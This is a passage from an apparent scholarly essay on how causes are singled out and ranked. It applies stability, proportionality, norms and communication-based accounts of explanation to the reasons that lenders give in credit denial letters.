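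A lender could try to fix some of this by tailoring its advice to the applicant. Barocas and colleagues point out that it would then need to know much more about her life, so trying to respect her autonomy would require intruding on her privacy or making choices for her. Whoever decides which features to mention also gains power over her and could steer her toward changes that benefit the lender. Giving her more options would reduce that power but reveal more of a model the lender may want to keep secret.

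People may not choose the easiest change even when the software identifies it correctly. Tominaga, Yamashita and Kurashima (2024), in *Reassessing Evaluation Functions in Algorithmic Recourse*, tested this with 362 participants. Whether participants accepted a recommendation didn't depend on how large a change it required. They were most willing to act on the smallest changes, but beyond those, size made no difference to their willingness.

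### Whose conduct the letter names

The cause a person could have controlled is often also the one they are blamed for. John could have driven more slowly, and he was at fault for speeding. In a denial letter, "balances too high" can work as advice but can also sound like an accusation.

Alicke argues that people readily see human actions as the controlling force behind bad events, even on weak evidence. In research he discusses, observers thought less of a fellow student whom they saw receiving electric shocks. He suggests that observers may treat agreeing to take part as a form of control. A letter that lists only the applicant's own conduct could have a similar effect on the applicant or anyone she shows it to. This extrapolates from studies of victims, and a form letter may provoke little reaction.

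The bank also controls some of the causes. It could lower its cutoff score, stop counting short histories, or have someone review borderline files. A preference for controllable factors selects the applicant's conduct only if we have already decided to ask what she could do differently. If the credit bureau had put a stranger's missed payment in her file, "missed payment" would be the correct reason under the mixed rule, but she would have to get the bureau to correct the record, because paying her bills on time would not remove it.

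## Stability, specificity and proportionality in the choice of causal variables

A lender could describe the applicant's "high balances" as a balance of $4,212, as heavy use of her credit limit, or as poor creditworthiness. Each description defines a different variable, so anyone ranking the reasons has to choose among them first.

Woodward (2018) argues in *Explanatory Autonomy* that causal claims can all be true and still differ in how well they explain. He has proposed several criteria for comparing them. Stability is whether a causal relation still holds when the surrounding circumstances change. Specificity is how finely we can control the effect by varying the cause. Proportionality is whether the cause is described with the right amount of detail.

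### Relations that survive a change of circumstances

A causal relation is stable to the extent that it holds across many background circumstances, especially ones we consider normal or important. Background circumstances are those the causal claim doesn't mention. Kinney and Lombrozo, in *Building compressed causal models of the world*, repeat Woodward's example of a genetic mutation that typically results in dyslexia. The mutation affects whether a child learns to read where schools ignore early reading problems, but makes much less difference where schools treat dyslexia, so the relation between the mutation and learning to read is unstable.

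*Stable Causal Relationships Are Better Causal Relationships* (Vasilyeva, Blanchard and Lombrozo, 2018) tested whether people care about stability. The 182 participants imagined being scientists on another planet, where lizard-like zelmos may get sore antennas from eating yona plants. In a first trial, eating the plants raised the rate of sore antennas by about 40 percentage points. A second trial also recorded whether the zelmos drank salty or fresh water. In the stable version, the plants raised the rate by 36 to 38 points with either kind of water. In the unstable version, they raised it by 83 points with salty water and 1 point with fresh water.

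The average effect was about the same in both versions, but in the unstable one participants were much less willing to agree that eating yonas causes sore antennas. They were also less willing to say that eating yonas had caused the sore antennas of a particular zelmo, Timmy, when they didn't know which water he had drunk.

A second experiment, with 393 people, tested whether the ratings only reflected the fact that the plants harmed just half of the zelmos. It varied the share of zelmos that drank the salty water from 30% to 70%. This had no reliable effect on the ratings, and participants gave the unstable relation lower ratings in every version.

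The third experiment used a more realistic story about folate pills and bone density, in which the pills helped either everyone or only people with one of two equally common gene variants. The 201 participants didn't know their own variant, so the pills offered them the same expected benefit in both versions. They were still more willing to consider taking folate when it helped everyone, but they were no more interested in a free brochure or in joining a clinical trial. Vasilyeva and colleagues also excluded another 119 people for failing a memory check. For both reasons, this is the weakest of the three experiments. Children may have to learn the preference, since Vasilyeva, Murphy and colleagues found in *It Depends* that reliance on stability changed with age among 141 children aged four to seven.

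Under the both-rule, the effect of high balances on denial is unstable, because balances matter only for applicants with short histories. The lender could instead write "high balances for someone with a short history", a reason that covers fewer people but from which they can learn when high balances lead to denial. Blanchard (2018) argues that the term "stability" mixes two virtues, which Vasilyeva and colleagues call breadth and guidance. The longer reason improves guidance without adding breadth.

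### Malnutrition and infection

Stability is another name for the robustness that helps explain why people single out intended acts. Woodward calls a cause robustly sufficient to the extent that it can produce the same effect under a range of conditions. Psychologists often measure this as a probability, such as the probability of the outcome when the cause is present and everything else varies as usual. Vasilyeva and colleagues point out that this measures average strength. The relation between folate and bone density had the same average strength in both versions of their story, but it was stable in only one.

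Some psychologists also let robustness depend on how common the cause is, which Woodward rejects. A poison that usually kills anyone who swallows it is just as deadly if people rarely swallow it. We want to know about robust relations partly so that we can apply them where the cause is more or less common, and a measure that changed with the cause's frequency would be no use for that. Woodward says the frequency of the background conditions doesn't count either, but this is less clear, because it could matter if we give extra weight to circumstances we consider normal.

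His example is a person weakened by malnutrition who catches an infection and dies. Malnutrition alone wouldn't have killed her, but once she was malnourished, many infections could have. If she had been well fed, she would have survived any of them, whereas if she had avoided this one, another might have killed her. Robustness therefore favors malnutrition as the cause, even in a place where malnutrition is rare.

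K, the score from the necessity-sufficiency model, is higher for the infection than for malnutrition, because any one infection is rarer. Doctors and coroners also usually write the infection on the death certificate, but Woodward expects people in public health to name malnutrition. He agrees with the public health choice, since strengthening a patient's immune system is probably a better plan than trying to prevent every infection separately. He knows of no experiments on which cause most people would name.

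The answer is less simple under the correlation model. Suppose 30% of people are malnourished, each of 20 infections independently affects 5% of people, and any of these infections kills a malnourished person but nobody else. The patient had only one infection. We can model her death with that infection alone or include the other 19 she might have caught.

| | Malnutrition | Her infection |
|---|---|---|
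| K, one infection in the model | 0.72 | 0.97 |
| K, all 20 infections | 0.89 | 0.97 |
| Correlation, one infection in the model | 0.19 | 0.54 |
| Correlation, all 20 infections | 0.75 | 0.06 |

K favors the infection whether or not the model includes other variables. The correlation model favors the infection without them but strongly favors malnutrition once they are included. These correlations don't take into account what happened to the patient. Setting the stability parameter s to 0.73 narrows the gaps but doesn't change the order. The choice of variables therefore settles the answer before anyone judges how normal each factor is.

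A lender could create the same structure by rejecting people who have high balances and at least one of 20 minor marks against them, such as a recent change of address. The mark that tipped the decision would be the unusual factor, but an applicant who removed it could easily pick up another before she reapplied.

### Specificity as information

A light switch gives us two settings and a dimmer gives us many, so the dimmer has more specific control over the brightness. In this sense, a cause is highly specific if it has many possible values and different values lead to different effects. (The word has another sense, in which a cause is specific if it has only one kind of effect. Smoking is unspecific in that sense because it causes many diseases.)

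Griffiths, Pocheville and colleagues (2015), in *Measuring Causal Specificity*, proposed measuring the first kind with information theory. The measure is the mutual information between interventions on the cause C and the resulting values of the effect E. Kinney and Lombrozo write it as follows:

I(C; E) = Σ q(c) × p(e | do(c)) × log₂ [ p(e | do(c)) / p(e) ]

The sum runs over every value c of the cause and every value e of the effect. Here q(c) is the assumed chance that an intervention sets the cause to c, p(e | do(c)) is the chance of e after that intervention, and p(e) is the chance of e averaged over all the interventions. The result is the average number of bits we learn about the effect from being told which intervention took place. One bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question whose answers are equally likely.

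Suppose a lender charges a different interest rate for each of four income bands. If we set income to each band equally often, the measure of specificity is 2 bits. If we set it to the top band 97% of the time and to each of the others 1% of the time, the measure drops to 0.24 bits, although the lender's rule hasn't changed. This is why Griffiths and colleagues concluded that specificity isn't well defined until we choose a probability for each state of the cause. We can use equal probabilities to measure how much control income could give over the rate, or realistic ones to measure how much it gives among the lender's actual customers.

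A decision on a credit application has only two possible outcomes, approval or denial, so no cause can provide more than one bit of information about it. Specificity therefore does little to distinguish one reason for a denial from another. It is more useful for explaining an interest rate or a credit limit, which can take many values.

### The pigeon and the scarlet target

The standard example of proportionality comes from the philosopher Stephen Yablo. A trainer teaches a pigeon, Sophie, to peck at red targets and nothing else. Sophie sees a scarlet target and pecks. We could say she pecked because the target was scarlet or because it was red. Both claims pass the basic test for causation, since changing the target from scarlet to blue would have stopped her. But "red" seems better, because "scarlet" wrongly suggests that she would have ignored a crimson target.

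Woodward's definition of proportionality, which Kinney and Lombrozo quote, favors the level of description that is most informative about when the effect will and won't occur. For Sophie, a pigeon trained to peck at red things, "colored" would be too broad because she ignores blue. If her trainer had taught her to peck only at scarlet, "red" would also be too broad.

Sorting targets into scarlet, other reds and everything else also predicts exactly when Sophie pecks, but the distinction between scarlet and other reds doesn't affect her pecking. Under Woodward's earlier definition, this three-way variable is less proportional than the simple choice between red and not red. Under his later one, the two are equally proportional because they are equally informative, so we can choose the simpler one. He also introduced a related idea, conditional irrelevance. For example, once we know that the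 target is red, its exact shade makes no further difference to whether Sophie pecks.

Kinney and Lombrozo measure the cost of a simpler description by the information it loses:

loss = I(detailed cause; E) − I(simpler cause; E)

Replacing the three-way variable with "red or not red" loses no information. The same formula can measure stability if the detailed description includes a background condition that the simpler one leaves out. For the zelmos, leaving out the water loses a lot of information in the unstable version and hardly any in the stable one.

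### Whether people prefer the simpler claim

Kinney and Lombrozo tested this in *Evaluations of Causal Claims Reflect a Trade-Off Between Informativeness and Compression*, using stories about invented mushrooms, insects and rocks. The mushrooms often grow bumpy stems in high-mineral soil, which can be high or low in sodium. Participants rated how good it would be to include various causal claims in a summary of the findings. A simple claim named only high-mineral soil, while a detailed one named high-mineral, high-sodium soil.

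In the first experiment, which had 450 participants, 70% of the mushrooms in high-mineral, low-sodium soil grew bumpy stems. In the second, which had 483 participants, 55% did. The rate in high-sodium soil varied between participants, so sodium made no difference for some and a large difference for others. The table shows how many participants rated the simple claim higher than the detailed one.

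| Effect of sodium | First experiment | Second experiment |
|---|---|---|
| None | 36% | 39% |
| Raises the rate to 85% | 21% | 10% |
| Raises the rate to 98% | 10% | 2% |

The simple claim became less popular as it left out more relevant information. When sodium made no difference, the simple claim's average rating was higher than the detailed claim's, as proportionality requires. But the preference was weak, and more than 60% of participants rated the detailed claim at least as highly as the simple one. Those who preferred the simple claim may have thought that mentioning high sodium implied that low-sodium soil wouldn't work, a possibility that Kinney and Lombrozo also raise.

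In half of the stories, the extra detail was a background condition, such as watering with salty water, instead of a finer description of the soil. The type of detail made no significant difference to how participants compared the claims, which fits the proposal that stability and proportionality both reduce to information loss.

These claims were about mushrooms in general, whereas a denial letter explains a single event. Kinney and Lombrozo cite a 2017 study by Bechlivanidis and colleagues in which people explaining particular events preferred concrete detail even when it didn't help predict the outcome. If that result applies to lending, applicants may like a letter that quotes their exact balance, whether or not the figure helps them.

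How much detail is useful also depends on what the reader has to decide. In *Building compressed causal models of the world*, Kinney and Lombrozo report six experiments in which 2,364 participants tolerated a simplified claim more when the missing information didn't matter for the decision at hand. "High balances" may be enough for an applicant checking whether the bank used the right file, but she needs a figure to work out how much debt to repay.

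Detail can also reveal what the speaker cares about. Kinney and Lombrozo, in *Tell me your (cognitive) budget, and I'll tell you what you value*, compare the claim that living among many families with children increases bicycle purchases to the same claim about *affluent* neighborhoods with many such families. The second claim may suggest that the speaker considers affluence important. Similarly, a lender that writes "short credit history in this country" tells the applicant something about what it pays attention to.

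### How much detail a credit reason needs

Suppose the lender counts balances as high when they exceed 80% of the credit limit. An applicant with a short history owes $4,212 on a $5,000 limit, and the lender turns her down under the both-rule. "Balance of $4,212" is too fine-grained an explanation. She can't learn from it that the lender would also have refused her at $4,100 but approved her at $3,900.

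We can compare descriptions by imagining that we set her balance within each tenth of her limit equally often. Balances in the top two tenths lead to denial.

| What the reason reports about her balance | Information about the denial |
|---|---|
| Which tenth of the limit it falls in | 0.72 bits |
| Whether it is above 80% | 0.72 bits |
| Whether it is above 90% | 0.27 bits |
| Whether it is above 50% | 0.24 bits |

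"Above 80% of the limit" is the proportionate description because it is as informative as the full set of tenths and simpler. The other two cutoffs are just as simple but are in the wrong place.

If "not creditworthy" means that the applicant fails the lender's test, it matches the denial perfectly and couldn't be simpler, so the formula would give it the highest score even though she learns nothing from it. Franklin-Hall (2016), in *High-Level Explanation and the Interventionist's Variables Problem*, similarly argues that such criteria can recommend explanations so general that they are almost empty. Gebharter (2023), in *Quantifying proportionality and the limits of higher-level causation and explanation*, reports that many philosophers consider proportionality problematic or ill-defined. One fix is to allow only variables that someone could change without already having changed the lender's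 verdict. This would allow her balances and exclude "creditworthiness", but the restriction has to be added to the formula.

The proportionate cutoff may also differ between applicants. Many scoring models have no built-in line at 80%, and each extra dollar of debt lowers the score a little. There may still be a balance at which an applicant's total score falls below the required minimum, but that balance depends on the rest of her file. It might be 80% for one applicant and 60% for another with a lower income, so the same printed phrase couldn't be proportionate for both.

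### Merging and splitting columns

How a lender divides its data into columns can decide which reason ranks first. Suppose another lender deducts one point from an applicant's score for every $100 of card debt and 25 points for a short credit history. An applicant with a short history owes $2,000 on one card and $1,500 on another. The baseline is an applicant with no card debt and a long history. Because the deductions add up, each input's Shapley value equals the number of points deducted for it.

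| Columns for card debt | Points lost | First reason |
|---|---|---|
| One for each card | Short history 25, first card 20, second card 15 | Short history |
| One for the total | Card debt 35, short history 25 | Card debt |

The applicant, the rule and her final score are the same in both rows. A lender could draw attention away from card debt by splitting it into more columns.

Proportionality offers a way to choose between the two tables. The lender's rule responds only to total card debt, so moving $500 from one card to the other would change nothing. The total keeps all the relevant information, so card debt should come first. If the lender took off twice as many points for debt on store cards, the total would no longer be enough, and there would be a good case for separate columns.

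The score for a merged variable doesn't always equal the sum of its parts' scores. Under the mixed rule, an applicant with all three marks against her had scores of 4/6 for the missed payment and 1/6 each for high balances and a short history. If the lender replaces the last two with one column that records whether an applicant has both, either that column or the missed payment is enough for a denial, so each scores 1/2. The merged column scores more than the 2/6 its parts had together, and the missed payment no longer scores higher than the other factors.

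### Choosing inputs that people understand

An input can be proportionate and still mean nothing to the person reading about it. Rossberg, Kleinberg and colleagues (2026), in *Integrating Feature Understandability into Feature Selection for Human-Centred Tabular Explanations*, tried to address this before training the model. They used one dataset for predicting which telephone customers would switch companies and another for predicting who smokes, and collected about 30 ratings from people of how understandable each input was.

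For each dataset, the researchers built one model from the five most informative inputs and another from the five that people understood best among the eight or nine most informative. The two models were almost equally accurate, at about 75% on both datasets (averaging the accuracy for each of the two possible outcomes). The researchers then used SHAP to produce short written explanations.

When 60 participants compared explanations in pairs, they tended to choose the ones from the more understandable inputs, with an estimated probability of 64.5% for the telephone data and about 72% for the smoking data. When another 59 participants rated the explanations one at a time, the difference was not significant. Participants reported which explanation they understood better, but their understanding was not tested.

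The near-equal accuracy is only between two sets of five inputs. In a separate check with all 24 inputs, models for the smoking data averaged 83% accuracy. Most of the loss therefore seems to come from using only five inputs, and choosing understandable ones added almost nothing to it.

For the smoking data, the change replaced a liver enzyme and a kidney marker with age and weight. The same person would therefore get different reasons from two models with nearly the same accuracy. The most important input in the more understandable model was height, which is familiar to everyone but very unlikely to cause smoking.

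## Is singling out one cause objective or a matter of interest?

A lender that merges two columns of data can change which reason comes first without changing a single decision. Cases like this support an old suspicion that nothing in the world makes one of an event's causes "the" cause. The argument, which goes back to Mill, runs roughly as follows:

1. Every event depends on a great many conditions.
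2. Without any one of them, the event would not have happened, so each is as necessary as the rest.
3. The real cause is therefore the whole set, which Mill called the total cause.
4. When people name one member of the set, something other than the way the event came about must guide them, such as what their listeners already know.
5. The choice therefore has no scientific basis.

Mill thought people leave out some conditions because these "will in most cases be understood without being expressed" (quoted in Franklin-Hall, 2015, *Explaining Causal Selection with Explanatory Causal Economy*). Lewis noted that people may pick causes that are abnormal, under human control, or good or bad, or "just those we want to talk about". He called this "invidious discrimination" and asked instead what makes something one of the causes at all. *Kolja Ehrenstein's Causal Pluralism in the Life Sciences* (Baxter,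 2023) uses the name Millian parity for the conclusion that any preference for some causes over others is arbitrary.

The last two steps are the weak ones. Two conditions can be equally necessary and still differ in how common they are or how easily someone could change them. And a choice can depend on our interests without being arbitrary. For example, the best road depends on where you want to go, but once you have a destination, it's a matter of fact which road is best. The experiments show that people's choices follow patterns, so they aren't capricious. But the patterns don't justify the choices, because people can be consistently wrong.

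The question matters in science because, as *Causal selection in context* (2025) points out, choosing causes capriciously would threaten the integrity of scientific explanation. Ross (2015), in *Causal Control*, argues that medical researchers instead select the causes of a disease by the type of control each one has over it, a principle that is partly pragmatic and partly objective.

### Backgrounds and comparisons

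One reply to Mill is that a causal question includes more than the event to be explained. J. L. Mackie proposed in 1974 that people look for causes within a "causal field", a background they take for granted. In a later version by Michael Strevens, the applicant's question would be "Why did the bank deny my loan, given that I applied and given its cutoff score?", so neither her application nor the cutoff score can be the answer. Germund Hesslow suggested in 1988 that the question instead includes an object of comparison. When the applicant asked why the bank had approved her sister, and then why it had approved her cousin, she changed that object.

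Franklin-Hall illustrates this kind of view with a red-eyed fruit fly. If we compare it with purple-eyed flies that grew up at the same temperature but carry a different gene, the gene explains its red eyes. If we compare it with flies that have the same gene but grew up at other temperatures, the temperature explains them, even though the fly itself is the same.

Her first objection is that people select causes even when they have no comparison in view. For example, they say that a brick broke the window, not that the absence of a wall in front of it did. Her second, more serious objection is that these views don't explain why people take some things for granted and not others. A defender can therefore always supply whichever unspoken background fits the answer people gave, which makes the views almost impossible to refute.

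### Causes that are cheap to state

Franklin-Hall's own proposal is that a good explanation states little and gives the event a large "stability boost". An explanation states less when it rules out fewer ways the world might have been. To measure the boost, we imagine many situations slightly different from the actual one and count those in which the event still happens. Then we add the proposed cause wherever it is missing, count again, and take the increase as the boost.

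Adding a dropped cigarette to every situation similar to the one in which a forest fire started would produce many more fires, but adding oxygen would produce almost none, because oxygen was already there. In a factory that pumps oxygen out, oxygen could easily have been absent, so its presence makes a fire much more likely and belongs in the explanation.

We can sketch the calculation for the lender by treating 100 typical applicants as the nearby situations. The both-rule denies 4 of them. If everyone had a short history, it would deny 40, a boost of 36. If everyone had high balances, it would deny 10, a boost of 6. "Short history" rules out the 90 applicants who lack one, and "high balances" rules out 60, so the boost per applicant ruled out is 0.4 for the short history and 0.1 for the high balances. Under the either-rule, denials would rise from 46 to 100 if everyone had a short history,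 and also if everyone had high balances. The boosts are equal, but "high balances" rules out fewer applicants, so its ratio is higher, at 0.9 compared with 0.6.

The sketch reproduces both inflation and deflation without referring to anyone's interests. Franklin-Hall herself counts fine-grained physical possibilities, which would be much harder to do for a loan. But she takes no position on whether the choice of nearby situations is objective, so interests may still affect that choice. The principle also has trouble with cases where someone breaks a rule. In the version of the pen story where professors always take pens and assistants never do, the assistant's action is the precarious one, but people still name the professor as the cause.

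### The neighbor and the Queen

A more radical reply is that norms are part of what "cause" means. Joseph Halpern and Christopher Hitchcock built such a theory, in which causation comes in degrees. We compare the most normal situation in which a pen is left because the professor didn't take one with the most normal situation in which a pen is left because the assistant didn't. Nobody breaks a rule in the first situation, so it is more normal, and the professor is therefore more of a cause.

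Bebb and Beebee explain a drawback this reply would have in *Causal selection and egalitarianism*. In their example, Jon goes on holiday, and his neighbor Jack promises to water his houseplant. Jack forgets and watches television instead. The Queen, who has never heard of Jon, also spends the day watching television, and the plant dies. It would have survived if either of them had watered it. Philosophers often claim that, intuitively, Jack's failure to water the plant was a cause of its death and the Queen's wasn't.

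If people who say this mean it and are right, then our ordinary concept of cause favors some of the things an event depends on over others. Most theories of causation are supposed to describe what that concept picks out, so causation itself would depend partly on who promised what. If the Queen had made the promise instead of Jack, she would have been the cause, even if both had spent the day exactly as they did.

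Statistical norms have the same problem, because whether an event is abnormal depends on which group of cases we compare it with. Jane eats lunch at her desk nine days out of ten, but today she has accepted an invitation and is at a café. Her absence from her desk is unusual for a weekday but usual for a day when she has accepted an invitation.

Someone could accept all this and keep a separate, neutral concept of causation for philosophy and science. Bebb and Beebee note that courts may also need one, to establish what harm a defendant's negligence caused before deciding whether he is legally culpable. But the ordinary concept would then be about something else, and they want to know whether we can defend the ordinary concept as neutral.

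### Three ways out

One defense is that people believe both failures were causes but avoid saying so. If a driver needs petrol and you mention a station down the road that you know is closed, you have said something true but misleading. "The assistant caused the problem" may be similarly misleading, because it suggests she did something wrong.

The evidence for this defense is mixed. In an unpublished study by Wesley Buckwalter, participants read about a computer that deleted emails because two people had logged on, one of them against the rules. When participants could answer that it happened because both logged on, more than 90% did. But in a 2015 study, Randolph Clarke and colleagues asked whether a driver who had broken no rule was "one of the causes" of a collision, and only 38% agreed even slightly. Telling participants beforehand that the collision had many causes made no difference.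 Joshua Knobe and Ben Fraser asked separately what a witness should say and what the witness believed. Participants still rated the rule-breaker much higher on the belief question, though the study was very small. So the defense probably explains many choices when people must name one cause, but not the whole effect.

A second defense is that people do judge that the Queen's failure is not a cause, but are mistaken. Thomas Blanchard and Jonathan Schaffer accept the mechanism Hitchcock and Knobe proposed in *Cause and Norm*, in which normal alternatives come to mind more easily. They call it a bias, because judging by what comes to mind easily also leads to mistakes about probabilities. Hitchcock and Knobe think the same mechanism shows people using the concept of causation well. As Bebb and Beebee point out, finding the mechanism doesn't settle which pair is right, and calling it a bias because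 the concept is neutral would assume the conclusion.

One experiment might give the bias view some independent support. In a version of Samland and Waldmann's gardener story with insecticides, participants who read a description again rated the rule-breaker as more of a cause. Others learned from slides that the two insecticides killed plants only in combination, and they rated the two gardeners about equally. Since the situation was the same, one group must have been wrong, but the experiment doesn't show which. The result also may not generalize, since rules affected people's choices in Henne and colleagues' videos of colliding balls.

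McDonald's *Norms in Actual Causation* offers a third defense, which allows people to be right without making causation depend on norms. On her view, one thing causes another only relative to a set of possibilities. The professor's action makes a difference relative to the possibility that only the assistant takes a pen, and the assistant's makes a difference relative to the possibility that only the professor does. Both relations hold whatever anyone thinks, and norms only affect which one people have in mind.

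Hitchcock has argued that a concept of particular causes would be useless unless it included norms, since we could already predict and explain events without it. McDonald replies that we may have the concept because of how it developed rather than because it is useful. When one ball touches another and the second moves off at once, people see the first launch the second. Infants seem to rely on such cues in their earliest causal learning, and recognizing these cues requires no knowledge of what is normal.

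Her view keeps causation independent of us, but Franklin-Hall's complaint about unspoken backgrounds still applies, because the view doesn't explain why people choose one set of possibilities over another. The argument from infancy is also incomplete, because McDonald concedes that norms might help make certain cues stand out even at that age, and that only further studies could rule this out.

### Answers to different questions

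Woodward thinks the dilemma rests on the false assumption that we have a single concept of causation. People ask many causal questions. For example, we can ask about a factor's total effect or only its effect along one route, and nobody concludes from this that causation is subjective. When we single out one cause, we are answering another such question. Our interests determine which question we ask, but that question often has an objectively correct answer.

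If Woodward is right, norms can influence causal selection without influencing every causal judgment. Suppose Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle, and hers arrives first and breaks it. Woodward expects people to name Suzy's throw as the cause, however often either of them throws rocks. He cites unpublished experiments with simulated collisions in which people gave the object that arrived first the highest possible rating and the other zero, regardless of their usual frequencies.

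Bebb and Beebee could reply that someone who says "the Queen didn't cause it" hasn't stated which question they are answering. Woodward therefore needs to identify the question independently of the answer, and he considers two main candidates.

The first is where it would be best to intervene in future. To start a fire where dry leaves are common and lit matches are rare, you would bring a match. To prevent one, you could remove either. The match is therefore at least as good a target for either aim, which gives inflation. Suppose instead that either of two diseases is enough to kill. To prevent deaths, you would fight the common one. To cause a death, either would do. The common disease is therefore at least as good a target for either aim, which gives deflation.

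The second candidate, which Woodward credits to Patricia Cheng, is the question of which cause most likely produced an effect of this kind. If a patient has symptoms that either of two diseases would produce, and we know only that she has one of them, we should suspect the more common one. This explains deflation directly. Explaining inflation takes an extra step, in which people ask why there might have been no fire. Either a missing match or a lack of dry leaves would be enough to prevent one, and a missing match is more common, so people credit the match when there is a fire.

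It is odd that people would reason like this when they already know both causes were present. Woodward replies that people also think about other occasions on the intervention account. He admits that people sometimes select causes they shouldn't, given their goals, which at least means we can use his account to criticize ordinary practice as well as describe it.

Gerstenberg and Icard's case of two blocked balls is a problem for both accounts. Like the two formulas, they seem to predict that people will favor the more common block, but participants had no preference. Woodward suggests that participants may have been asking how to bring about the same result again, in which case either block would do. But that question would also make people indifferent when either ball was enough to send the third one through the gate, and in that case they preferred the ball that usually got through. The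 account fits both results only if people's aim changes from case to case, and without a reason for the change, this is the kind of adjustment Franklin-Hall objected to. The lack of preference between the blocks is a bigger problem for Cheng's extra step, which requires people to favor the more common of two absences.

### Explanations as advice

The intervention account makes more sense if explanations are addressed to a listener. Kirfel and colleagues stated the idea in the title of a 2024 conference paper, *Do as I Explain: Explanations Communicate Optimal Interventions*. Harding, Gerstenberg and Icard (2025) developed it into a general theory in *A Communication-First Account of Explanation*. They start with a neutral notion of cause, so that "because" can introduce anything that contributed to the event. On their account, an explanation is good to the extent that it helps the listener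 make better decisions.

In their main example, a house with a thatched roof burns down during a drought. Bob, whose own roof is thatched, asks Alice why. He knows about the thatch and the drought, but not whether the fire needed the thatch, the drought, both, or either one. In fact it needed both. "Because of the thatch" rules out one of his four possibilities, and "because of the drought" rules out another, so the two answers are equally informative. But only the thatch matters to his decision about replacing his roof, so it is the better answer. (With the payoffs in the example, a perfectly rational Bob would replace the roof whichever answer he heard. The thatch answer helps because the model lets him make mistakes, and it makes this one less likely.)

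Often the speaker doesn't know what the listener has to decide. Harding and colleagues then assume that he is playing a "manipulation game". He chooses one factor, and someone draws a situation at random, according to how common each one is. He scores a point if changing his factor would change the outcome. For the lender, the chances of scoring are:

| Factor chosen | Both-rule | Either-rule |
|---|---|---|
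| Length of credit history | 40% | 60% |
| Card balances | 10% | 90% |

Changing the history matters only for the 40% of applicants with high balances under the both-rule, and only for the 60% with low balances under the either-rule. A helpful speaker would therefore name the short history in the first case and the high balances in the second, as people tend to do. The sketch of Franklin-Hall's principle produced the same four numbers, so on this simple reading, a cause that stabilizes the outcome and takes little information to state is also a good target for intervention.

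Harding and colleagues also cite earlier experiments in which listeners who knew which cause was normal could infer, from the cause a speaker named, whether the outcome had needed both. This inference can mislead listeners when speakers don't follow the usual pattern. For example, an applicant who knows that short credit histories are rare and reads "short credit history" as the reason she was turned down may conclude that the lender uses the both-rule. If the lender actually uses the either-rule, she could pay off her cards and be turned down again.

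The theory assumes a speaker who knows all the facts and wants only to help, though Harding and colleagues say later versions could drop both assumptions. A lender may know its own rule, but it has its own interests. The manipulation game is also meant for speakers who don't know what the listener wants, but a lender can safely assume that a rejected applicant wants the loan.

### The lender's choice of question

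An old example from the philosopher N. R. Hanson, which Harding and colleagues discuss, concerns a death on the road. A physician blames a hemorrhage, a barrister the driver's negligence, a carriage-builder a faulty brake, and a town planner the tall shrubs at the bend. They don't contradict each other, because each names a different part of one causal story for a different audience. A denial letter has several possible audiences too. For an applicant with high balances and a short history, their questions have different answers:

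| Question | Both-rule | Either-rule |
|---|---|---|
| What would she have to change to get this loan? | Either factor, and she can pay down her balances | Both factors, and her history will take time |
| Why did the bank approve someone with the same balances? | Her history is short | The bank approves nobody with those balances |
| Which factor most often decides the outcome for typical applicants? | Length of history | Card balances |
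| Which factor, if nobody had it, would prevent more denials? | Neither, because removing either prevents all of them | High balances |

Every answer follows from the rule and the figures, and anyone with access to them could check it. But the rule doesn't determine which question to answer. If Woodward is right, a lender can't defend the reasons it chooses as simply "the true causes", but its choice needn't be arbitrary either. The lender has to decide whom the letter is for and what that person needs to know. It should decide this before it sees the applicant's file, and tell her which question it has answered. Otherwise it could pick whichever question gives the most convenient reason, and nobody could show that the reason was wrong.

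Answering the third question also requires choosing a population. One applicant in ten has a short history, but among 21-year-olds it might be nine in ten. If 40% of them have high balances, then under the both-rule changing their balances would alter the decision 90% of the time and changing their history only 40% of the time. The first reason on a 21-year-old's letter would then depend on whether the lender compared her with all its applicants or with people her own age.

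## Absences and omissions as causes of a denial

An applicant who is new to credit may get a denial letter that mostly lists things she doesn't have. Two of the four reasons in the CFPB's credit-scoring letter are of this kind, and so is "no credit file" on the longer form. These reasons cite absences, which are things that don't exist or didn't happen. An omission is an absence in which a person doesn't do something, such as pay a bill.

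### Too many causes or too few

*Absence and Abnormality* (Vaassen, 2022) describes a dilemma. If an absence is a cause whenever the outcome depends on it, then the missing bank reference helped cause the denial, but so did every stranger with good credit who failed to guarantee the applicant's loan. The same problem arose in the example of the neighbor and the Queen, who both failed to water Jon's plant.

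The view that absences are never causes rules out some obvious causes. Some philosophers hold this view because they think a cause must pass energy or some other physical quantity to its effect. But in a cocked revolver, a spring pushes on the hammer and a catch called the sear holds it back. Pulling the trigger only moves the sear out of the way, so the gun fires because the sear is no longer blocking the hammer. If absences can't be causes, it is hard to explain how pulling the trigger fires the gun.

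One solution is to count an absence as a cause only when the missing thing ought to have been there. Judith Jarvis Thomson and Sarah McGrath defended views of this kind in the 2000s. In McGrath's version, the outcome must depend on the absence, and the missing thing must be a "normal preventer" of the outcome. Something is a normal preventer if, in the most similar situations where the outcome is prevented, it is normal for that thing to prevent it. A neighbor who promised to water a plant is a normal preventer of its death, but the Queen isn't. The norm needn't be moral. An alarm clock that stays silent can cause someone to miss a meeting, because alarm clocks are supposed to go off.

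Many philosophers shorten this to the claim that absences are causes only if they are abnormal. Vaassen calls this the categorical claim and argues that McGrath didn't propose it.

### How people judge omissions

In *Cause by Omission and Norm*, Henne, Pinillos and De Brigard (2016) tested whether people's judgments fit the categorical claim. In one story, Zach doesn't warn his teammate Harmon about an opponent, who then knocks Harmon out of the game. When the rules allowed Zach to speak, 21 of 29 participants agreed that his silence caused Harmon to go out. When the rules forbade him to speak, 7 of 29 agreed.

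In another story, a machine breaks down because neither Janet nor Kate oils it. When only Janet was expected to oil it, 96% of participants agreed that her omission caused the breakdown, and 21% agreed that Kate's did. When Kate also had a duty to oil it as the backup, 92% agreed that her omission caused the breakdown, and 95% still agreed that Janet's did.

Participants might have been guessing what the experimenters wanted to hear, so Henne and colleagues also used a memory test. They told 136 people that Kate's not oiling the machine "allowed" it to break down, and later asked them to recall the verb. Of those who had read that Kate was the backup, 71% wrongly remembered "caused", compared with 48% of the others, in whose version Kate had no duty. The difference supports the view that norms matter, but the 48% doesn't fit well with the claim that normal omissions aren't causes at all.

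It is less clear whether people treat omissions as weaker causes than actions. Clarke, Shepherd and colleagues tested this in *Causation, Norms, and Omissions* using a collision between Greta, who had broken no rule, and Rachel, who had run a red light. Participants agreed about equally that Rachel's "driving into the intersection" and her "not stopping" were among the causes. Because those phrases describe the same conduct, a second experiment distinguished the action from the omission more clearly. Average agreement was 6.08 out of 7 when Rachel turned left and 5.98 when she didn't brake.

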